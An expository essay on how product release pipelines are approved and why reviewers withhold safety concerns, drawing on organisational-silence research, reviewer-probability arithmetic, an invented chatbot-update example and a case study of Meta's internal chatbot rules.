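# Organisational silence and the suppression of safety concerns in product release decisions

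## How a product release is approved

Before a company releases a new product or version, several people usually have to agree that it is ready. The product moves through a *release pipeline*, an ordered series of testing, review and approval stages. Some points in the pipeline are *gates*, which the product may not pass without a decision. A reviewer's recorded approval at a gate is a *sign-off*.

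The people who make release decisions depend on what others tell them. Engineers, testers and lawyers often know things about a product that don't appear in any test result, and sometimes they keep those things to themselves. Researchers call the widespread withholding of concerns by an organisation's members *organisational silence*. In a release pipeline it is hard to detect afterwards, because a reviewer who kept quiet about her doubts leaves the same sign-off as one who had none.

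### From build to rollout

Engineers first freeze a build, one exact version of the product, so that all later reviewers examine the same thing. Software now does much of the testing that follows. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes such a gate for applications built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The software scores each build on five dimensions and passes it if every score meets a fixed threshold. It rejects the build if any score falls below a critical level, such as 70% of its target. Narrow misses go to the engineering team to resolve manually.

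*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) treats missing evidence more strictly. It can lead to human review or to a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to a pass. Each metric is set to observe, review or block, and a failure on an "observe" metric appears in the results but has no other effect. Whoever writes the settings therefore decides which failures count, except for a fixed list of critical failures.

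Specialists in safety, security, law and company policy then review the product. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 account of how the company released software at the time, describes one such review. The security team scheduled it four to six weeks before release and allowed between a few days and six weeks to complete it. The reviewers went back over the known ways of attacking the product, reran tools where the results looked wrong, and reopened security problems that the product team had deferred or rejected, which gave old objections another hearing. The company's more recent *Security development and operations overview* still requires a final security and privacy review for new features and material changes.

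The separate reviews come together at a launch meeting. For example, the Fedora Project, which makes a free version of the Linux operating system, holds a "Go/No-Go" meeting before each public release. Representatives of development, quality assurance and release engineering must all agree that the product is ready, and if it does not meet the release criteria, the release is delayed by a week. Once they declare it ready, no later test result can reverse the decision, and copies start going out to servers around the world.

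Most large online services avoid a single moment of that kind. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the company typically uses a staged rollout, installing new server software on a few machines in one data centre, then throughout that data centre, and then everywhere, with a period of observation after each of the first two stages. If the new version misbehaves during either period, the installation tools automatically restore the old one. This is called a rollback. It makes a mistaken approval much less harmful, and is part of the reason a company can sometimes launch 70 changes in a week. Rollback has limits, though. Google could repair a bug in its web mail within hours or days, but could not do the same for software already on people's phones. Monitoring also detects only the kinds of problems that someone thought to monitor.

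### Finding, advising, deciding and overruling

Firms tend to call everyone in this process a reviewer, which hides large differences in power. The finder notices a problem. An adviser judges how serious it is and recommends what to do. The decider chooses whether to release the product, and often someone more senior can reverse that decision. A person with *blocking power* can stop a release, while a person with *advisory power* can only recommend that someone else stop it.

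Microsoft's old procedure kept these roles fairly separate. If a tool or a tester found a security flaw that the product team did not want to fix before the deadline, the team asked its security adviser for an exception. If she thought the risk was tolerable, she could grant one, and the product passed "with exceptions", which went into a log for the next release. If she refused and they found no compromise, she could not approve the product and the team could not release it. The team could then fix the flaw or take the matter to higher management. If the team escalated, it and the adviser wrote a joint report, covering the risk and the business reasons, for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. The adviser could therefore block a release only until the two executives decided, but she could rely on them seeing the risk in writing first.

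The RAPID scheme, which the consultancy Bain sets out in *Decisions Who Does What*, divides the roles differently. People with "input" supply facts and judgements but have no veto. A tester would normally be in this group. People who must "agree", such as executives responsible for legal compliance, have to sign off before a proposal can go forward. One person makes the decision, so that a single person is accountable for it.

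One person may hold several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Google's launch coordination engineers were impartial advisers to the product teams, but also gatekeepers who signed off on launches as safe. When Google set up the full-time team in 2004, it also made these engineers responsible for speeding up launches. Google dealt with the conflict by giving them incentives that put reliability first, and acknowledged that another company might choose differently.

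Some objectors are outside the approval structure. Chromium's *Launching Features* sets out the release process of the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Developers must ask other browser makers and a web standards body for their views and show that they have engaged with any criticism, but the project sometimes ships a feature despite these groups' objections, so their power is almost purely advisory. A written rule can also block a release without anyone exercising judgement. Fedora's quality team, for example, must refuse approval if any accepted "blocker" bug remains open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve AI companies with published safety policies, nine of which set conditions for halting deployment.

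### Two voting rules

Underneath the variety lie two basic ways of turning opinions into a decision.

One way to approve a release is to go ahead unless someone blocks it. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many volunteer software projects, calls its version "lazy consensus" and explains it as "silence gives assent". A developer announces a change and says she will make it in three days if nobody objects. The rule is quick and saves busy people from approving trivial changes. But a colleague who is on holiday, or afraid of an argument, counts the same as one who has read the change and likes it.

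The other rule is to release when one accountable person approves. European medicines work this way. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), no batch of a medicine may go on sale until a "Qualified Person" has certified it, and until then the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine. The certificate goes into a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. American federal computer systems have a comparable figure, the official who, in the words of NIST's *authorizing official* entry, can "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable risk. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

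Under this approval rule, the product is held back if the decider says nothing, but silence from anyone else still favours release because the decider sees a file with no problems recorded. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things, one of which is that the certification is on record. She may delegate all 21 of the other points in the rules, which cover matters such as test results, audits and open investigations, so she is accountable for much that she knows only from other people.

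Real pipelines mix the two rules. Chromium requires three approvals from a group of senior developers before a feature ships. In *Launching streamlined intent process*, Stenback (2023) announced six review gates in the project's tracking tool: privacy, security, enterprise use, debuggability, testing and approval by the same senior group.

Apache uses different rules for different decisions. One qualified member can veto a change to the code, and nobody can override the veto, but it is void without a technical justification. Nobody can veto a release. It needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee and more votes for than against, and in most cases the release manager makes the final decision. Apache also allows fractional votes, and it defines a vote of −0.5 as disliking an idea without being able to find "any rational justification" for the feeling. Few formal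 procedures let people register a hunch like this, though only whole-number votes are binding on a release.

### Why firms add reviewers

Firms have good reasons for building long approval chains, most obviously the need for specialised knowledge. Google found that engineers who understood their own product very well could still be unfamiliar with what happens when millions of people use it at once. The questions on its launch checklist were simple, but the reasons behind them were complex, and a new launch engineer needed about six months of training. The company also tried to add a question only if somebody could show why it mattered, ideally by citing an earlier launch disaster.

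Another reason for requiring a signature is that someone has to be able to show a regulator, a court or a minister who judged the risk acceptable and on what evidence. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives accountability as the purpose of its authorisation step. The signature protects the firm and may also make the person signing consider the decision more carefully.

The third reason is that people make mistakes, and a second person may catch them. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the arithmetic in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Suppose that a reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. If two reviewers must both approve, a good project gets through with probability p₁² and a bad one with probability p₂². If either reviewer's approval is enough, the probabilities are p₁(2 − p₁) and p₂(2 − p₂).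 Put in invented figures, with each reviewer approving 90% of good updates and 30% of bad ones:

| Rule | Good updates released | Bad updates released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 9% |
| All of five must approve | 59% | 0.2% |

Whether the extra safety is worth the lost good updates depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz value the outcome as αx₁f₁ − (1 − α)x₂f₂, where α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and f₁ and f₂ the chances that each kind is approved. Using the figures above, and assuming nine in ten updates are good, a second approval is worthwhile once the loss from a bad release is about four times the gain from a good one. That condition is easy to meet for a product that could seriously hurt people. Their later paper, *Committees,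 Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), finds the same trade-off in committees, where requiring a larger majority leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong rejections.

I would not lean on the last row of the table, though, since the multiplication holds only if every reviewer judges afresh.

 A reviewer who approves because four colleagues already have adds a signature and no protection.

Reviews also take time, and Google observed that engineers tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially close to a deadline. It responded by giving low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist, and by 2008 about 30% of reviews were in that category. Even so, by the company's own account, the difficulty of launching a small new service there had become legendary by 2009.

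### An invented example

A company updating the AI model behind its chatbot might require the update to pass five gates, with ten people signing off along the way.

| Gate | Who signs off | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated tests | Two engineers | The scores meet the thresholds |
| 2. Hands-on testing | Two testers | Conversations with the model show no serious fault |
| 3. Specialist review | Four people, one each for safety, security, legal and policy | The update meets the requirements of their field |
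| 4. Launch meeting | The head of product | The update may go out |
| 5. Staged rollout | One operations engineer | The update may go from 1% of users to everyone |

The head of product decides whether to release the update, and the chief executive can overrule him. Reviewers at the first three gates can block the update by refusing to sign off, but only if they can point to a failed test or a breached requirement.

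The new version's test scores are good, and better than the current model's. But one of the two testers at gate 2 has spent a week talking to the new version and thinks it behaves oddly. She cannot say exactly how and has no measurement to show anyone, so the company's rules allow her to advise on the release but not to block it.

She may be wrong. One person's impression is weak evidence, and the scores rest on far more conversations than she could hold in a week. But good scores don't settle the matter, because an average can easily hide a small but serious fault. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who evaluate products built on language models, one participant called the models "pretty unpredictable", and another said that a single wrong word could invalidate an entire clinical report. The company needs the head of product to know about her doubt when he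 decides, and there are four points at which it can get lost.

1. She does not say it. She looks at the scores, decides that she has nothing solid, and signs off. Nobody else in the company ever learns that there was a doubt.

2. Her report softens it. She tells the other tester that something is wrong with the model, but by the time the two of them have written their summary, this has become "minor differences in tone". The softening may be her own work or a colleague's, and it need not be dishonest.

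3. A later gate does not receive it. Her report is frank, but it stays in the testing team's files, and the launch meeting sees a page of scores and a row of approvals. If a manager removes her comment on purpose, that is suppression; more often, perhaps, the form simply has no box for it.

4. The decider hears it and proceeds. The head of product reads her comment, weighs it against the scores and the cost of delay, and releases the update anyway. Here the pipeline has delivered the information, and the open question is whether he judged it well.

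## What organisational silence is and how it is measured

Organisational silence exists when a company's employees normally keep their concerns to themselves, for example when testers routinely sign off on products without mentioning their doubts. A single tester doing so is not enough. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, introduced the idea in 2000. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their original article, they say that they want to explain why employees stay silent en masse, rather than why a particular person does.

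### Morrison and Milliken's model

The model begins with senior managers. Like most people, they find criticism threatening, and they find it more threatening and less believable when it comes from subordinates. Many also hold beliefs they seldom state: that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that top management knows best, and that agreement is healthy and dissent should be avoided.

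Managers who think this way keep decisions to a small group, provide few channels for upward communication and rarely survey their staff, because they expect to learn little from the answers. If an employee objects to a planned change, they assume that the change threatens her personally or that she hasn't understood it. When they want an opinion, they tend to ask people who already agree with them.

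Employees talk, watch what happens to each other, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. Morrison and Milliken call this a climate of silence. The belief can easily be exaggerated. If someone criticises a decision and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, her colleagues may connect the two events, whether or not her manager did. As the story spreads, people become convinced that critics get punished.

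Organisational silence tends to sustain itself. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, which confirms their managers' low opinion of them, and managers who hear no complaints may conclude that everyone agrees. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse when senior managers have worked together for a long time, when they differ from other staff in age, sex or ethnicity, and when the hierarchy has many levels. Release pipelines commonly have many levels, and the person who handles the product may be several levels below the person who decides whether to release it.

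Morrison and Milliken built this model from earlier research on feedback, trust and group decisions. They did not test the whole chain, which would be hard to do because it starts with beliefs that managers don't express. Some links could also exist without the others. For example, a company with open-minded managers might still have a climate of silence left over from their predecessors.

### Kinds of silence

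In 2001, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished *quiescent* from *acquiescent* silence. In quiescent silence, a person has a concern, cares about it and knows she could speak, but fears the consequences. In acquiescent silence, she has given up, accepts the situation and hardly considers speaking. The difference matters to anyone trying to end the silence, because a frightened employee may talk as soon as it looks safe, but a resigned employee is no longer looking for a safe chance to speak.

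Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, added *prosocial* silence, in which someone withholds information to benefit other people or the organisation, as when a lawyer rightly keeps a client's secret.

These kinds of silence don't all vary together. Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, covers a study that compared motives for silence in 33 countries. In countries where people more readily accept large differences in power, they reported more acquiescent and prosocial silence, but no more silence out of fear.

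All three kinds require a concern to withhold, and that separates them from several things that can look the same from outside.

| | Does the reviewer have a concern? | Does the decider hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to say | No; she noticed nothing, or never looked | There is nothing to hear |
| Agreement | No; she considered the matter and is satisfied | There is nothing to hear |
| Silence | Yes | No; she chose not to mention it |
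| Suppression | Yes | Usually not; someone else stops it |
| Overruling | Yes | Yes, and he goes ahead |

Secrecy doesn't fit in the table because it concerns what people outside the company are told. A company may hide a product's faults from the public while its own staff discuss them freely. Suppression and silence also become harder to tell apart over time, since staff may stop objecting after a manager punishes someone for it.

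### Why counting objections does not measure silence

Researchers use the word *voice* for telling someone with the power to act about a problem, concern or idea when one could have kept quiet. Silence means withholding it, and is largely separate from voice, so a company where people raise many objections can also have a lot of silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of 162 papers and found a correlation between the two of only −0.15. Squaring that gives about 0.02, so how much a person speaks up accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in how much she withholds.

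On a single issue, voice and silence are opposites, because a tester who sees odd behaviour either mentions it or doesn't. But over a year she may report forty bugs and keep three serious worries to herself, which makes her high on both voice and silence. A colleague who notices very little will be low on both.

Voice and silence also have different main predictors. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up will change something. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks, such as admitting an error or objecting, without being punished. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that Sherf and colleagues could explain, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, the figures were 11% and 85%. These are shares of the explained variation and do not show how much of the total variation was explained.

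A second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Perceived impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the other way round. This makes reverse causation less likely, although a third factor could still cause both the perceptions and the behaviour.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea of a climate of silence, which treats the belief that speaking up is dangerous and the belief that it is futile as parts of a single belief. If Sherf and colleagues are right, a sense of futility mainly makes people contribute less, while a sense of danger mainly makes them hold things back. A company could then persuade its reviewers that their comments count, receive many more comments, and still not receive the ones that feel risky to make.

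There is also less evidence about silence than about voice. The voice results in the meta-analysis came from more than 50,000 respondents, and the silence results from about 12,500.

### What 40 interviews found

The best-known figure on silence comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), which drew on interviews with 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them, or 85%, recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, which means many of them had still withheld a concern.

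The interviewees could name more than one topic:

| Concern they felt unable to raise | Interviewees (of 40) |
|---|---|
| A colleague's or boss's competence or performance | 15 |
| Problems with how the organisation works, or ideas for improving it | 14 |
| Pay | 11 |
| Disagreement with company policies or decisions | 9 |
| Their own careers | 8 |
| Ethics or fairness | 8 |
| Harassment or abuse | 7 |
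| Conflict with a co-worker | 6 |

Much of this has little to do with products. The closest match to a release concern is probably in the second or fourth row. For instance, one man at a not-for-profit organisation said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. The 85% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many reviewers withhold doubts about a release.

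Twelve people said they had kept quiet because they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven were afraid of damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and nine feared for their jobs or promotions. Eight didn't want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. One of them was protecting his predecessor, who was about to retire and would have looked bad. This was prosocial silence, but it still kept the information from his employer. Thirteen people also cited their inexperience or low rank.

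Milliken and colleagues also asked whether co-workers felt the same unease, and 26 of the 34 thought so. The interviewers counted a yes only if the person gave some basis for it, such as remarks colleagues had made in private. This is the part of the study that bears on *organisational* silence, although it rests on what people believed about their colleagues.

The sample is small and unusual. All 40 participants were part-time MBA students at one university, mostly young, who volunteered after hearing that the study was about speaking to superiors. People with a story to tell may have been more likely to sign up. But Milliken and colleagues suspect that MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak their minds, which would make them under-report silence. The headline question also asked whether participants had *ever* kept quiet. The interviewers did ask how often, but the published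 results contain no figures on frequency, so someone who kept quiet once in four years counts the same as someone who does so every week.

### What other methods miss

A questionnaire can reach thousands of people and measure how often they withhold concerns. But it depends on their willingness to admit it, and it covers only the subjects its designers thought of. In her 2023 review, which drew on 158 papers from leading journals, Morrison points out that the standard scales don't cover raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. She considers this the field's largest blind spot, since researchers have said little about cases like Enron, where people knew something was wrong and said nothing.

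Some surveys instead measure how open people think their organisation is. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Perceived encouragement is not a direct measure of silence, because people may speak without encouragement or keep quiet despite it.

To avoid having to guess what people have noticed, researchers can run an experiment in which they give each participant a problem and see who reports it. However, participants' careers don't depend on whether they speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that traced silence to a feeling of powerlessness. The research combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. Agreement between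 such different methods is stronger evidence than another survey would be.

All these methods tend to miss people who have resigned, as a survey of current staff would. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020), in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice*, observe that organisational behaviour scholars, who produced most of the work described here, treat silence as the alternative to voice, while industrial relations scholars treat quitting as the alternative. Several of Milliken's interviewees had left a job, or described colleagues who had, partly because nobody could raise problems.

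Wilkinson and colleagues also note that research in organisational behaviour has concentrated on suggestions for improvement, and has mostly assumed that employees and management want the same things. Someone who objects to a release, by contrast, is asking the company to give something up. In a review, Morrison reports that people who point out problems become more anxious afterwards, while people who make suggestions feel prouder. Research on suggestions may therefore underestimate how hard it is to object.

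### A hard case: Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Global News, citing Reuters, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

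Organisational silence requires that someone held a concern and withheld it. The approvals do not show whether any approver did so, because they are compatible with every row of the earlier table.

Meta's explanation implies that its staff had nothing to say. Its spokesman Andy Stone called such content "inconsistent with our policies", according to The Decoder, and a letter from Senator Markey's office says the company maintains that the passage was included in error. A lawyer could certainly approve a document of that length without reading every line. But an oversight is also the least embarrassing explanation for Meta. The rules included examples of acceptable remarks to an eight-year-old, so whoever drafted them had thought about the subject in some detail.

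There is also evidence that people at Meta did speak up about closely related questions. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18, and the global head of safety agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but the generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta says the state chose its documents selectively and that they show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

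If the messages are representative, overruling explains some of what happened better than silence does. But the messages don't settle the question about the rules. Objecting to chatbots that play minors is different from objecting to the passage about talking to children, and Sherf and colleagues found that people who speak up on one issue may well keep quiet on the next.

Meta's later change of policy doesn't show what its reviewers thought at the time either, because a company can rewrite a rule just because the press has seen it. Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) describes rules from September 2025 that prohibit sensual content with teenagers, but also stop the chatbot from advising them on puberty, contraception or consent.

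Better evidence would have to date from before the approval. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and marked-up version of the rules and said he intended to learn who had approved them. Drafts could show that someone questioned the passage and then dropped the point, or that an approver commented on the surrounding pages but not on the passage itself. To find doubts left out of the drafts, an investigator would need private messages from the time or confidential interviews with the approvers, who now know the outcome and may remember doubts they never had.

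A company can check for silence by comparing many of its own releases. After every sign-off, it could anonymously ask each reviewer whether they still had a doubt that the decision-maker should have known about. Suppose ten people review each release, and each answers yes one time in five. If their doubts are unrelated, all ten will be free of doubt in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of releases. In practice the doubts will overlap, since everyone is reviewing the same product. But even if all ten always doubted the same releases, at most 80% could be unanimous without anyone holding back. If 95% of the company's releases have ten approvals and no recorded reservations, some doubts are being withheld or suppressed. Reviewers who don't trust the survey will hide their doubts there too, so the test is more likely to miss silence than to detect it falsely.

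## Why people keep concerns to themselves

A tester who thinks a new chatbot behaves oddly has to judge how much trouble speaking up will bring her and whether it will change anything. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that the model has a serious fault and, if it does, a 20% chance that her comment would lead the head of product to delay the release. She then has a 6% chance of preventing a bad release, so speaking up is worth it to her only if preventing one matters at least about 17 times as much to her as the trouble she expects. If she had a failed test to show people, she might raise those estimates to 90% and 80%, and preventing a bad release would need to matter only about 1.4 times as much as the trouble.

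An employee speaks up about a safety concern if pqB > C, where q is the chance that she is right, p the chance that anyone acts on the concern, B the value she places on preventing the harm, and C the loss to her from speaking up. A vague doubt is unlikely to meet this condition because both p and q are low. She would also bear the loss herself, and soon, while most of the benefit would go to users she will never meet.

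### Fear and futility

Hardly anyone makes this calculation, and people may not combine the two judgements in this way. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, fear of speaking up was associated mainly with silence, and a belief that it is pointless mainly with a lack of voice. If people combined the two judgements, each would reduce voice about as much as it increased silence. Sherf and colleagues explain the difference with two systems that psychologists think regulate behaviour, one that moves people towards rewards and one that moves them away from harm. A tester who believes her comments improve products will look for chances to make them. But she may keep a particular comment to herself if she expects to be told off for it, however useful she thinks it would be.

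Fear of speaking up is often reasonable. James Detert, a management scholar, points out in an article for the University of Virginia's Batten School that employers can dismiss about three-quarters of American workers for almost any reason, and that the constitutional right to free speech does not bind private companies. He lists social exclusion and career damage among the common fears. A single bad experience can produce both fear and a sense of futility. A man working in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that he had raised a concern about some policies and been told to shut up. He would have gone further but could not risk his job, and he described himself afterwards as a "yes man".

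In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article co-written by the researcher Ethan Burris. In another study, Burris and his colleagues found that futility was 1.8 times as common a reason for silence as fear. According to an article in BusinessDay, the Cornell data included 439 full-time employees. If the percentages refer to that group, the gap between futility and fear is about 26 people.

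Whether fear or futility appears to be the main reason for silence depends partly on how researchers sort the replies. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, futility ranked slightly above fear for one's job or promotion, but below fear of a bad label and fear of a damaged relationship. Respondents may also understate their fear, because it is harder to admit than a belief that nobody would have listened, which puts the blame on the boss.

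Marisa Rosen, in *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a column for organisational psychologists, writes that "apathy may be more common than fear", and cites a meta-analysis of research on silence. That meta-analysis combined 168 samples with about 63,000 employees, but its main results concern what silence is correlated with, not how many people give each reason for it. If everyone at a company thought speaking up was pointless, that belief could be the most common reason for silence there, but it could not explain why some employees are more silent than others.

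So the Cornell figures and the findings of Sherf and colleagues can both be right. The meta-analysis that Rosen cites supports their finding that psychological safety explains much of the variation in silence. The Cornell question also covered ideas for improvement, which people may well drop because they think nobody would act on them. When raising a doubt could delay a launch and annoy a senior manager, fear is probably a more important reason for silence than the survey suggests.

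### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard, gave the usual definition of psychological safety in 1999, describing it as a belief shared by the members of a team. Researchers commonly measure it by asking each team member to rate seven statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis, drew on 136 samples with more than 22,000 people in nearly 5,000 groups.

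The definition concerns a single team, but a release decision usually involves several. The tester may feel safe with the other testers, with whom she has argued about bugs for years, and much less safe at a launch meeting with managers she has met twice. A company that surveys each team separately could get excellent scores from all of them and still learn little about how safe people feel at that meeting.

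Staying silent may protect an employee in the short term but leave her worse off over time. *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023) describes a study that followed employees over time and found that abusive supervision made them more afraid and more silent, and that their silence was followed by more abuse. The effect was stronger among less assertive people.

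### Rules learned before the meeting

Some people keep quiet even when their manager is approachable and nobody around them has suffered for speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) argue that this is because employees hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. People learn these beliefs from parents, teachers and sports coaches long before they meet their current boss, and apply them at work without checking whether they fit. Detert and Edmondson developed this explanation in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation.

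The beliefs include the following, applied here to the invented launch meeting.

| Belief | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|
| Speaking up harms your career | She expects the head of product to remember her as the person who held up the launch, though he has never punished anyone |
| Do not speak without solid data or a solution | She has an impression and no measurement, so she decides to collect examples first, and the update goes out before she has enough |
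| Managers feel that they own the current way of doing things | The head of product chose this update, so she assumes he will take a criticism of it as a criticism of him |
| Do not embarrass the boss in public | Her team leader has just told the meeting that testing went well, so she waits to catch him alone afterwards |

A person following an unspoken rule about when to speak up may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." To a tester, waiting for better evidence looks like professionalism, so the rule is hard to find with a survey about fear. Knoll, Neves and colleagues write in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that employees can usually state their implicit beliefs if asked, but don't notice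 the beliefs affecting what they do.

Knoll and colleagues doubted that childhood fixes these beliefs. They thought that coworkers who watch a manager respond to a challenge, and discuss it at lunch, would come to hold similar beliefs, and that eventually everyone would know the rule without discussing it. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. Members of the same team tended to share implicit beliefs, as did members of the same organisation. These shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers accounted for how open the manager was and how welcoming the organisation seemed. However, the data could not show the beliefs forming over time, so the researchers' explanation of how they come to be shared remains a hypothesis.

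The rules people follow about when to speak up are sometimes right. Rosen cites research in which people who presented a solution along with a problem received better performance ratings, and people who often shared poor ideas came to be seen as incompetent. An employee who waits for solid data may therefore be serving her own interests. But the company loses out, because an early, uncertain warning can be more useful than a well-documented one that arrives after the release.

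### The reluctance to pass on bad news

People also dislike giving bad news, even when it is not about them and they expect no punishment for it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the *mum effect*. Later researchers attributed it to the discomfort of delivering the news.

Hierarchy seems to make the problem worse. Milliken and colleagues review several studies in which subordinates played down the negative parts of what they told their superiors. Employees who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor appeared to do this most, although the evidence is inconsistent. This helps explain how "something is wrong with the model" can turn into "minor differences in tone" without anyone telling a lie. The effect also compounds at each level of reporting. If a tester, her team leader and a department head each made a warning sound a fifth less serious, it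 would sound about half as serious by the time it reached the launch meeting.

Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* reports that the failure of the Phoenix payroll system has cost Canada's federal government $1.5 billion, and that people have attributed it to a culture that "does not reward those who share negative news." Some staff did raise concerns, but were told they were not being "team players". Managers therefore heard at least some of the warnings, and their responses gave other employees a reason to stay quiet.

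### Self-reports and experiments

The main objection to this research is that most of it relies on the same people, often in the same questionnaire, to report both what they believe about speaking up and how often they keep quiet. Respondents who are unhappy with their jobs may answer both questions negatively, which would produce a correlation even if beliefs and silence don't affect each other. Others may keep quiet out of habit and decide afterwards that speaking up would have been pointless.

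Studies that question the same people repeatedly partly address this. The six-month study by Sherf and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour might be causing the beliefs. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, describes a longitudinal study linking silence out of fear or resignation to later burnout, and Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar note that the burnout in turn led to more silence. Such studies can show which came first, but they still rely on what people report about themselves, and none of the researchers could randomly assign employees to intimidating managers.

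Experiments support the mum effect and the link between silence and a feeling of powerlessness described earlier. The evidence on implicit voice theories comes from a mix of methods. Detert and Edmondson relied heavily on interviews and surveys, but Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, used both laboratory and field methods. A later experiment with teams supported the idea that a leader can counteract such beliefs by visibly behaving in a way that contradicts them. The claim that futility is a more common reason for silence than fear rests on self-reports alone. An experiment could not settle it, because the experimenter decides how frightening or futile to make speaking up.

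These findings may not all apply to software teams. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar found few studies of voice and silence in software development. In one experiment, people responded to a scenario about a software project whose members worked in different places. The scenario varied the participant's experience, the offending colleague's role and whether the participant was responsible for reporting the problem. Some of these factors, which the general literature treats as important, appeared not to matter. Participants had no job at stake, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the general literature. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar proposed using a questionnaire to test the distinction between impact and safety directly on software teams, but this would again produce only self-reports.

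### Inside software and AI teams

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI teams discuss their doubts. Its 16 participants came from two teams at an American technology company, one team at a European streaming company, and a group of activists included for comparison. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually and asked how the game differed from discussions at work.

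One woman said she would expect to have a "significant enough concern" before starting a conversation about it at work. Other participants described similar thresholds. A colleague at the same company had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. At the streaming company, a participant described large meetings where it is hard to object because approving emojis and enthusiastic messages fill the chat while someone presents a new technology.

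The woman with the "significant enough" threshold belonged to a team that assesses the ethics of the company's products. It was the only company team that played the game with its manager, and its members said they did not censor or filter themselves in front of her. The two statements may describe different settings, since the threshold could apply mainly to conversations with other departments. But implicit voice theories would also predict this combination, because someone who has absorbed a rule about which concerns deserve a conversation would not feel that she was censoring herself when she followed it.

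On other teams, participants said they could talk about "weird or risky" things because the boss wasn't there, and one said they would not have mentioned the monitoring software on employees' laptops in front of managers. A colleague's expertise could also discourage people from speaking up. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken. In the earlier formula, his seniority lowers q, her estimate of the chance that she is right.

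Participants also described concerns as "out of scope", which avoids the question of whether they are correct. Engineers dismissed some worries as edge cases that would never happen. The company's internal tools contained specific questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic data, and left less room for wider effects on society. One participant observed that harms nobody can measure tend to be harder to get solved, which is the difficulty the tester faces.

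Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI fairness work in which some employees feared that raising fairness issues would hurt their careers or get them labelled troublemakers. A checklist could help these employees, because they could point to an item on it instead of appearing to make trouble on their own initiative. But it doesn't help anyone raise a concern that isn't on the list, and may make that concern look less legitimate than before.

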